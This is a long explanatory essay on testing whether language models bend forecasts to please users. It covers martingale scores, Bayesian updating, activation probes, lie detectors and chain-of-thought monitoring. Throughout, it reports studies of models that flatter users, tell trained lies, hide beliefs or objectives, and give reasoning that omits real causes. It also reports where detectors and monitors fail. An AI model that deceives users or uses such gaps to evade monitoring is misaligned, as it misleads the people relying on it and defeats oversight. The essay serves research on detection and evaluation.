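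Now suppose the model adds 0.98 in log-odds to every forecast to encourage the founder. It reports 80% before the trial, then 89% after a good result or 57% after a bad one. The expected second forecast is 77.5%, so a 20-point exaggeration causes an expected fall of only 2.5 points. The forecasts fall further as more evidence arrives, and across many such launches they will have fallen by 20 points on average once the outcomes are known. The outcome test is the martingale test applied to the last revision, and a test that stops earlier can miss most of a steady bias.

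### Martingale tests of language models

He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, applied this idea to six models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, as they reasoned about a question step by step. The questions came from forecasting sites, a forum where people invite others to change their opinions, and decisions about which academic papers to accept. A separate model read each step and scored the confidence it expressed from 0 to 1. The researchers then fitted

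change in belief = intercept + M × earlier belief

The *Martingale Score*, M, should be zero. A positive score means that high initial beliefs tend to rise and low ones tend to fall, relative to the average change, which would be expected if the model's reasoning favored its initial belief.

The score was positive in 51 of 54 combinations of model, prompt and type of question. It averaged 0.037 for forecasting and 0.103 for the opinion forum. At those rates, two beliefs that started 40 points apart would move further apart at each step, by about 1.5 points in forecasting and 4 points in the opinion forum. Telling the models to think critically made almost no difference on average. When a model instead debated a copy of itself about a forecasting question, none of the scores differed significantly from zero.

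Combinations with scores further from zero also tended to have worse Brier scores. This makes the test useful for questions without known answers, but part of the pattern may come from how the models write. If a model opens with a vague remark and ends with a firm conclusion, the judge may score the opening near 50% and the conclusion near 90%. This would produce a positive score even if the model was equally confident throughout and showed no stubbornness.

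Random errors in measuring beliefs have the opposite effect. If the judge rates a belief too high by chance, the next rating will probably be lower, so the change will seem predictable. Suppose the standard deviation is 20 points for true beliefs and 10 for measurement errors. A rational forecaster would then get a score of −0.2, because the errors account for a fifth of the variance in the measured beliefs. Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains*, worked out a correction for this bias. The bias can't explain the results of He and colleagues, because it would have lowered their scores rather than raised them.

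With the correction, Akke and colleagues found the opposite tendency in five newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The models chose chemistry and biology experiments in batches and saw the results after each batch. They changed their beliefs about the best ingredients too much in response to new results, particularly the first ones, even when the prompt gave plenty of chemical background. The two studies may not conflict, because the models in the earlier one received no new data and had only their own reasoning to respond to.

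Beliefs can also drift without new evidence or a user to please. *From Drift to Coherence* had a model generate a series of answers to the same multiple-choice question and found that its probabilities drifted over the early answers. A predictable revision by itself is therefore weak evidence of a motive.

To look for a motive, the evaluator needs to add the user's attitude to the regression. The Martingale Score uses only the slope, so it would be zero for a model that raised every forecast by five points while talking to an eager founder. The intercept would show the increase. If, given the same evidence, forecasts rise for eager founders and fall for gloomy ones, the founders' attitudes are probably influencing the revisions.

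### Do models update by Bayes' rule?

The martingale test checks only the average revision. Bayes' rule also determines how far a forecast should move after each piece of evidence, given how likely the model thinks that evidence is in cases that end in success and in cases that end in failure.

Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, asked models for their starting belief, likelihoods and updated belief in separate conversations. Their *Bayesian Coherence Coefficient* is the correlation between a model's actual changes in log-odds and the changes its own likelihoods imply. They tested models from five families before any training on human preferences and found that larger and more capable models scored higher. But a correlation ignores scale, so a model that always moved half as far as its likelihoods imply would get a perfect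 score.

Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025), in *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions In Large Language Models*, measured how far models depart from Bayes' rule when they update their forecasts. They gave seven models some of a patient's measurements, asked whether the patient had diabetes, then revealed the rest and asked again. The second answer typically differed from the one Bayes' rule implied by 24 percentage points for Llama 3.1 8B and about 50 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. For every model except GPT-4o, the second answer also predicted the diagnosis less well than the first, despite the extra information.

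Those gaps are probably too large because the researchers measured belief by the probability of a "T" or "F" reply, as in one version of their betting test. That measure can make a small change in belief around 50% look huge.

Departing from Bayes' rule doesn't always make forecasts worse. Chen, Jörke and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian*, compared several ways for models to take in evidence. They measured each method's *information processing gap*, which is its deviation from a Bayesian update. Some methods were nearly Bayesian, but those that seemed to follow a learned rule of thumb often did better on the final task.

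This can happen when a model's likelihoods are wrong. Suppose a model says that a good trial result occurs before 80% of successes and 20% of failures, but the true figures are 60% and 40%. From a 50% prior, Bayes' rule gives 80% with the model's figures and 60% with the true ones. If the model cautiously moved only halfway to 80%, it would report 65%, which is inconsistent with its own figures but more accurate. So a large gap, like the Bayesian error that Atwell and colleagues measured in their sycophancy test, isn't enough to show that a motive has distorted the forecast.

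*Are language models rational?* (2024) questions whether rules for changing beliefs over time apply to these models at all. It argues that what counts as evidence for a model is unclear, and that when developers retrain a model, the change isn't a rational process for the model itself. Tests within a conversation partly avoid this objection. The model's parameters stay fixed, so the evaluator is checking whether its answers to prompts with and without the evidence fit together.

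### Shifts that last and shifts that fade

Economists who study markets separate the part of a price change that lasts from the part that fades. An evaluator could do something similar with a model's forecasts by removing a social cue from the conversation and keeping the evidence.

Suppose a model gives a launch a 60% chance of success. The founder then reports a trial result that is twice as likely before a success as before a failure, and adds that the launch means everything to them. The model raises its forecast to 82%. The evaluator deletes the personal remark, keeps the trial result and asks again. If the forecast falls to 75%, the trial result accounts for a rise of 0.69 in log-odds, which is the amount it justifies, and the remark accounts for the other 0.42.

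The evaluator also has to decide what to do with the text the model wrote in between. If the model can see its earlier answer of 82%, it may keep the new forecast high, since models tend to stick to their visible answers. But deleting everything the model wrote would also remove any lasting effect of the remark. Deleting the remark and the number but keeping the model's reasoning may be the most informative version. If the forecast stays at 82%, the remark has probably influenced the arguments, perhaps by leading the model to describe the trial too favourably.

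No published experiment appears to have run this test on a social cue. Shapira and colleagues came closest by telling models that the user wouldn't see the answer, but they left the user's claim in the prompt. *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025) defines a belief shift as a change in a model's statements or behavior after it has accumulated context, such as another agent's arguments or its own reading. This definition compares a model with all of the context to the same model with none, so it doesn't separate the effect of a cue from that of the evidence that came with it.

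Akke and colleagues used a similar design with a nonsocial cue. Their agents normally saw a list of earlier experimental results and could also use a statistical tool fitted to the same data. When the researchers removed the list but kept the tool, the agents chose less familiar experiments, and their choices more closely matched their stated plans to explore. The list had therefore influenced the agents in some way beyond giving them information they could get from the tool.

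If the founder withdraws a factual claim, such as the trial result, the forecast should fall back. So a shift that fades is a sign of flattery only if the part the evaluator removes has no bearing on the outcome.

### How well models forecast now

AI systems now forecast about as accurately as the best human forecasters on standard questions. The Forecasting Research Institute reports in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (2026) that several systems' accuracy is statistically indistinguishable from that of *superforecasters*, people with exceptional forecasting records. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, compared a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots on Metaculus. The professionals had led by 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025, but in this comparison they led by 0.26, which could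 easily be chance (p = 0.935).

The ForecastBench comparison is less certain than it seems. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the superforecasters last made predictions for it in 2024, so their current score is an extrapolation. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, but the Forecasting Research Institute also acknowledges the problem and planned a new round for autumn 2026. Some questions also come with a market price. *The copier line* (Dominus, 2026) calculated that, after allowing for the number of tests, none of the 527 forecasters tested by August had beaten the price they were given. A system could therefore score well on those questions by staying close to the price.

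Models do worse without outside information. In *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, Li, Li and Cong (2026) gave six models 3,000 resolved Polymarket questions and no way to look anything up. On the later questions, four Claude models had Brier scores between 0.183 and 0.192 (lower is better), while always forecasting the overall frequency of YES would have scored about 0.216. A shift like the one in the example of hopes and fears, which worsened the score by 0.018, would remove more than half of that advantage.

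These results concern accuracy more than calibration, and the most detailed recent calibration figures need careful interpretation. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nel, 2025) tested five models on 300 Kalshi questions and found all of them overconfident. GPT-5.2, the worst of the five, gave numbers above 90% on 104 questions, but only 34% of those events happened, an apparent gap of 62 points.

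The scoring may have misread the model's answers. The prompt asked for "yes" or "no", followed by the model's confidence that the answer was "yes". By another count in the same paper, GPT-5.2's yes-or-no answers were wrong on only 28% of the questions where it gave a number above 90%. Both figures make sense if the model often wrote "no" and then stated its confidence in "no". That would also explain why it gave a number below 50% only once in 300 questions, although most of the events didn't happen. If so, it was right 72% of the time when it was about 96% confident, so it was still overconfident, but by 24 points.

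None of these tests measures the effect of the person asking, so a model could match the superforecasters and still inflate a founder's forecast.

### Waiting for outcomes

The outcome test takes time, and the developer may have replaced the model before the result is known. A forecasting system appears on ForecastBench's main leaderboard only after 50 days, and a founder may need a year to find out whether a launch has succeeded.

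This check also needs many comparable cases. To have an 80% chance of detecting the gap between 55% and 82%, an evaluator needs about 43 events in each group. For a shift of 0.2 in log-odds instead of 0.65, the number rises to about 465. If many of the launches depend on the same economy, their outcomes aren't independent, and the evaluator needs more events.

Forecasts on resolved questions can be checked immediately, but the model may already know the answers. *AI forecasting in 2026* casts doubt on several claims that models beat superforecasters because those claims rely on resolved questions, and many of the studies report problems with leaked information. Li and colleagues tried to avoid leakage by separating out questions that resolved on or after June 30, 2025. But they estimated that the training data of three of the four Claude models extended beyond that date, in one case to January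 2026. Leaked answers probably didn't help much, since the fourth model, Claude Opus 4.1, had the best score.

Sports offer a faster source of new questions. *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents* (2026) used 104 matches played over five weeks, whose results didn't exist when the models made their forecasts. An evaluator could run the outcome test on such matches by telling the model that the user supports one of the two teams, chosen at random. But a model that doesn't favor the user's team may still give founders overly optimistic forecasts about their companies.

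Some questions never resolve, such as how a launch would have gone in a season the founder didn't choose. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, lists these conditional forecasts among the main remaining challenges for AI forecasters. An evaluator can still check whether they are consistent with the model's other forecasts.

Forecasts can also affect which questions resolve. Suppose a model tells many founders that their launches have a 40% chance of success, and most of them cancel. Those who go ahead may know something encouraging that they left out of their plans, so perhaps 60% of their launches succeed. The model would then look too pessimistic, even if 40% was the right forecast for the whole group. An evaluator can avoid this problem by using forecasts that the founders didn't see before deciding whether to launch.

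## Evidence from inside the model

An evaluator who can't wait for an outcome can examine a model's internal activity, the values it computes while producing an answer. Suppose a model reads a launch plan that shows a missed deadline, then tells the founder that the launch is on schedule. If its internal activity resembles what false statements normally produce, the model may represent the claim as false while affirming it.

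### How a probe works

A *probe* is a simple classifier trained on a model's internal activity. As a language model processes each word, every layer of its network produces a list of numbers, often several thousand long, called *activations*. To build a probe for truth, a researcher usually follows these steps:

1. Collect statements labelled true or false, such as "Lyon is in France" and "Lyon is in Peru".
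2. Run the model on each statement and record the activations at one layer.
3. Find a weight for each activation, so that the weighted total is high for true statements and low for false ones.
4. Check the weights on statements left out of step 3.
5. Apply the same weights to claims the model makes itself.

In a common version, the score is

log-odds of "true" = b + w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + …

where the h's are the activations, and b and the w's come from step 3. A strongly negative score for "the launch is on schedule" would suggest that the model represents the claim as false. Token-probability confidence can't show this, because it measures what the model is likely to write.

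The tests described here mostly concern plain facts. Forecasts are harder to probe, because "a 60% chance of success" is neither true nor false. A researcher could train a probe on launches with known outcomes, but it would learn to predict success from anything useful in the activations, including information the model doesn't use in its forecast. *Not One Belief* (2026) warns more generally that a probe can learn a task itself instead of revealing what the activations represent.

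### Where the labels come from

The labels are the weak point because they should record what the model believes, which researchers can't look up. Labelling statements by whether they are true works only for facts the model knows, because a mistaken answer can still be honest.

Researchers can use the model's own neutral answers instead. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) defines a model's *default belief* as what its ordinary assistant persona says consistently when it has no incentive to lie. The researchers asked each question five times and dropped those on which the model disagreed with the accepted answer. This method has the same weakness as the neutral questions in the MASK benchmark. If a motive also shapes the neutral answer, the probe will learn to classify that answer as the belief.

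Another option is to create lies by telling a model to lie or training it to. But a model told to lie may only be playing a role, and training can change what a model believes. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) gives the example of a model trained to claim that the sky is green. The model is lying only if it still believes otherwise. The researchers, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, surveyed seven families of models that others had trained to hide something. They found limited evidence that the models held the beliefs they were supposed to be lying about.

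Labels can also be wrong for more ordinary reasons, such as a flawed labeling rule. In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 review their first set of labels, and about 25% of the labels changed. Most of the changes concerned sycophancy. The original rule had counted an answer as sycophantic if it moved toward the user's opinion, even though many of those answers would have changed by chance.

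### Truth and what the user wants to hear

A probe can classify every training example correctly and still measure the wrong thing. Suppose a model's activations contain one signal for whether a claim is true and another for whether the user wants to hear it. If every user in the training examples wants the truth, the two signals always match, so the probe could be reading either one.

| Claim | Truth signal | "Wanted" signal | Average of the two |
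|---|---|---|---|
| True and wanted (in training) | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| False and unwanted (in training) | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| False and wanted | −1 | +1 | 0 |
| True and unwanted | +1 | −1 | 0 |

A probe that reads any one of the three columns will fit the training data perfectly. But if the founder hopes to hear that a late launch is on schedule, one probe will score that claim as false, another as true and the third as uncertain. If examples from the last two rows were added to the training set, only a probe that reads the truth signal would fit perfectly.

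*The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) examines this problem in models trained with rewards. If a probe is trained only on examples from settings where the model is supposed to answer truthfully, the true answer and the prescribed answer are always the same. Such a probe may score worse than chance when the model is supposed to deceive, but that doesn't show that the model no longer represents the true answer. The paper recommends training the probe on both kinds of setting where labelled examples exist, and using the same fixed probe to compare the settings.

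According to EleutherAI's *aletheia retrospective*, a review of a lie-detection contest, each of the five linear probes tested gave significantly reversed scores on at least one unfamiliar dataset. The confusion in the table would produce such reversals, but so could other differences between datasets. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) notes that truth probes may also respond to how coherent or likely a statement sounds. That would matter for a founder's plan, which usually describes success more fully than failure.

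A model's activations can differ between agreeing with a user who is wrong and agreeing with one who is right. Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (*Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, 2025) separated both kinds of agreement from flattering praise by comparing average activations, then adding the differences back to see how the model's behaviour changed. This helps an evaluator find sycophancy, but it doesn't reveal what a sycophantic model believes.

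A model may no longer hold a belief that contradicts its answer. *Not One Belief* trained a probe on a model's first answers and applied it unchanged as the user replied. In Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, the probe's reading followed whichever answer the model ended up keeping. Either the conversation had changed the belief, or the probe was measuring commitment to an answer. *Believe It or Not* (2025) planted false facts in models through prompts and further training. Truth probes then scored the planted facts as true and the original facts as false. So if a founder's enthusiasm has changed the model's estimate, a probe will find no conflict, even if the founder's reasons were poor.

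### Sycophancy in a single weight matrix

Some researchers have looked for the motive instead of the belief. In work presented at the ICML machine-learning conference in 2026, Noël traced sycophancy in ten of eleven open models to one *weight matrix* each. A weight matrix is a table of learned numbers that turns one list of activations into another. Mathematically, any such matrix W is a sum of simple parts,

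W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each part detects one pattern (v) in the incoming activations and writes another pattern (u) in response, with strength σ. Noël weakened the strongest part or parts of the chosen matrix and left the rest of the model unchanged.

The more Noël weakened these parts, the less often the models sided with a mistaken user. The rate fell by 31 to 77 percentage points, depending on the model. Strengthening them raised sycophancy by 18 points on otherwise neutral prompts. Because the effect ran in both directions, the matrix appears to help cause sycophancy.

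The edit had mixed effects on the models' other abilities. Noël reports in *Sycophancy Is Often a Single-Layer Phenomenon* that strong compression damaged them, and that the damage didn't grow in proportion to the change. On Gemma-4-E2B, a small Google model, the edit both reduced sycophancy and improved reasoning. As with training against user pressure, a lower sycophancy rate doesn't guarantee more accurate answers.

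All eleven models had between 1 and 14 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading models, so the result may not carry over to the systems most people use. The edit failed in Mistral 7B, where compliance was spread across many parts of the matrix. Noël had predicted this from the model's weights before testing its behaviour. The same calculation could show whether a larger model is suited to the edit, though only the developer could do it for a closed model.

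Other studies have reduced sycophancy by changing other parts of a network. *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues, 2026) had the most success with a few of the middle layers' *attention heads*, which carry information from one word to another. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* found that a few heads in the early layers carried the user's opinion, however the user phrased it. Disabling them reduced sycophancy substantially and left factual accuracy largely intact. *A Few Bad Neurons* (2026) picked out about 3% of the neurons to change, in the layers that process each word separately.

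These results can all be right, because a user's opinion has to pass through several stages to affect an answer, and blocking it at any of them may be enough. There may also be more than one kind of sycophancy, so an edit that removes one kind could leave another. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, compared 13 versions of models from five families at different stages of training and found two kinds with different origins. One kind, dropping a stated answer when the user objects, was largely absent before the models learned to act as assistants and present in every version afterwards.

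### Lie detectors on unfamiliar lies

To get better labels, Cooney and colleagues trained 13 models to hide a belief and kept only training examples whose written reasoning showed that belief. One type of model believed that the user was female but denied knowing the user's gender. To check for this belief, the researchers asked for a French translation of a sentence about the user's trip to a bakery, because French grammar requires the writer to choose a gender. On new tasks like this, the models based on Qwen 3.6 acted on the belief in 78% of cases and those based on Qwen 3.5 in 60%.

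They tested three detectors that don't rely on written reasoning. The first was a standard probe developed by Apollo Research. The second probed the activations behind the model's yes-or-no answer to "did you lie in the last message?" The third looked for a pattern in the probabilities of the model's answers to 50 unrelated yes-or-no questions. *Balanced accuracy* is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers cleared, so guessing scores 0.5. The *ranking score* is the chance that a detector rates a random lie as more suspicious than a random honest answer.

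| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | Ranking score, prompted lies | Ranking score, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| "Did you lie?" probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

On trained lies, the best of these detectors was wrong 35% of the time on this measure, and the other two did no better than guessing. The ranking scores fell less. The Apollo probe still tended to give lies higher suspicion scores than honest answers, but the cut-off that Cooney and colleagues had set on ordinary conversations no longer separated the two. An evaluator would need labelled examples of the new kind of lie to correct the cut-off.

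Cut-offs also caused problems in earlier work. The original study of the Apollo probe reported that it caught at least 96% of lies while wrongly flagging 1% of ordinary answers. After Cooney and colleagues corrected the released code, it caught 73%. If one answer in a hundred is a lie, a detector with those rates will flag about 73 lies and 99 honest answers in every 10,000, so most of its alarms will be false.

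Hopkins and colleagues trained whole Gemma 3 models as detectors. They collected lies from 12 settings, including false statements to the press and deliberately weak chess moves, and trained the models on half of the types of lie. The ranking score rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on those types but reached only 0.70 to 0.75 on the others, barely better than asking an untrained model. The detectors seem to have learned what each setting looked like. Training on one kind of feigned inability helped with another, but training on factual lies didn't help with role-play.

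Asking a capable model whether a transcript contained a lie worked better, with Qwen3-235B scoring 0.98 to 0.99. Models generally did better when asked about "the AI in this conversation" than about themselves. Asking will probably fail if the motive also affects the answer, as it did in Cooney and colleagues' models, which had learned to deny their behaviour.

Lies that nobody created for an experiment give a more natural test. Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026), in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, used Chinese models that often make false claims about subjects such as the Tiananmen Square protests but sometimes answer correctly. They trained probes on 306 unrelated pairs of examples. In each pair, the model gave the same answer twice, once after an instruction to be accurate and once after an instruction to be inaccurate. In an 8-billion-parameter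 Qwen model, these probes detected false answers nearly as well as the model did when asked to check them, but in a 32-billion-parameter one they did worse. The researchers labeled answers by comparing them with a list of facts and left out ambiguous ones, so the test shows that the probes can detect clear falsehoods, but not that the model knew each one was false.

### Training models to be honest

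Casademunt and colleagues also trained the models on general examples of honesty unrelated to the censored subjects. Over ten answers to each question, the smaller model stated 26% of the listed facts before this training and 73% after it. The training didn't teach the additional facts, so they must already have been in the model. But ordinary chat examples also made the model more truthful, so some of the gain may have come from weakening the censorship training. No method removed all the false answers.

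*Evaluating Honesty and Lie Detection in AI Models*, a paper by Anthropic researchers, reports a similar improvement. General honesty training raised the honesty rate from 27% to 65% across five test settings.

*Spilling the Beans* (2025) trained models to admit factual mistakes and found that they also became more likely to confess hidden objectives in unfamiliar settings. Those objectives came from prompts, and according to the paper, the result may not extend to objectives acquired in training. The method also requires a model to be able to put its objective into words, so it may not work on a model that has only picked up a habit of encouraging founders.

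### Visible reasoning as evidence of motive

Many models write out their reasoning before answering, and an evaluator can search it for a motive. This has sometimes worked. For example, when GPT-5 knew that its rating would help predict stock returns, it mentioned a bank's coming failure in its reasoning. Cooney and colleagues' most accurate detector, a second model that read the reasoning, had a balanced accuracy of 0.82 on lies that models had been trained to tell. That figure is partly circular, because the researchers had chosen training examples in which the reasoning revealed the belief.

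Mentioning a motive in the reasoning is much stronger evidence that it affected the forecast than leaving it out is evidence that it didn't. Suppose a model mentions the founder's hopes as a reason in 30% of the cases where they shifted its forecast and 1% of the cases where they didn't. A mention multiplies the odds of a shift by 30, while the absence of a mention divides them by only 1.4. If the model wrote down less of its reasoning and the 30% fell to 5%, a mention would multiply the odds by 5 and the absence of one would barely change them.

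If a model's written reasoning doesn't mention a simple motive, that is especially weak evidence that the motive is absent. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) argues that models can't complete some tasks without writing out their reasoning, and *Monitoring Monitorability* found that longer reasoning generally reveals more. A model might need to write out the steps of a complicated plan to mislead the founder, but it doesn't need written steps to add ten points to a forecast.

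The written reasons may also be wrong without being an attempt to hide the real ones. In one of Hopkins and colleagues' settings, examples in the prompt taught models that a star marked the correct answer. The models then chose starred wrong answers and justified them with facts about the subject, without mentioning the star. Hopkins and colleagues suggest that the process that produced the explanation may have had no access to the real cause of the choice.

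Visible reasoning is also becoming less complete. The UK AI Security Institute reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that leading models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. In the technical paper behind that report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) tracked the properties that make it possible to monitor models and found that many were weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected.

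OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) links the trend to general progress in AI models. Models that predicted text better after initial training could also do more reasoning without writing it down, and some changes in network design had the same effect. If this pattern holds, developers will find it hard to improve their models without making the written reasoning a poorer record of how the models reach their answers.

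### Checking a probe without knowing the belief

The case for internal evidence is strongest when a model believes 60% but reports 80% and acts on 80%, because its choices will never contradict its reports. Smith and colleagues describe a common argument that only methods that look inside a model can help in such cases, since a capable enough deceiver would behave almost exactly like an honest model. But they don't think detecting sycophancy requires such methods. For a founder worried about ordinary flattery, changing who asks the question takes less work than using a probe, and the results are easier to interpret.

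It is hard to find out whether a probe works on a model that misreports consistently. The test requires a model known to believe an event is 60% likely while reporting and acting on 80%. Researchers can know about the 60% only if it shows up somewhere, perhaps in the model's written reasoning or its answers to another user, and then the misreporting isn't fully consistent. Cooney and colleagues call this a form of circularity, because proving that a model holds a contrary belief is already a kind of lie detection. Researchers can therefore test probes only on lies they can detect another way, and have to assume that the probes also work on the rest. That assumption is risky because probe performance drops sharply between prompted and trained lies.

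Under the working definition of belief, an internal signal of 60% counts as a belief only if it affects the model's answers or choices. A probe's reading is therefore more convincing if it predicts something the evaluator hasn't yet seen. For example, if a probe reads 60% while the model tells the founder 80%, the evaluator could check whether the model's advice to a bank about the same plan fits 60%. The evaluator could also change the signal directly, as Kumaran and colleagues did with confidence, to see whether it influences the forecast. But a signal for encouragement would influence the forecast too, so this test alone can't show that the signal is a belief.

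Cooney and colleagues distinguish two uses for lie detectors. One is to support claims such as "there is at least a 95% chance that this model doesn't believe it has a certain goal", which they consider far from achievable. The other is to help auditors decide where to look, which only requires a detector to respond to something that tends to accompany lying. An evaluator could use a probe that ranks lies above honest answers three-quarters of the time to choose which of a thousand forecasts to repeat with a different asker, but couldn't use it to show that the rest were honest.
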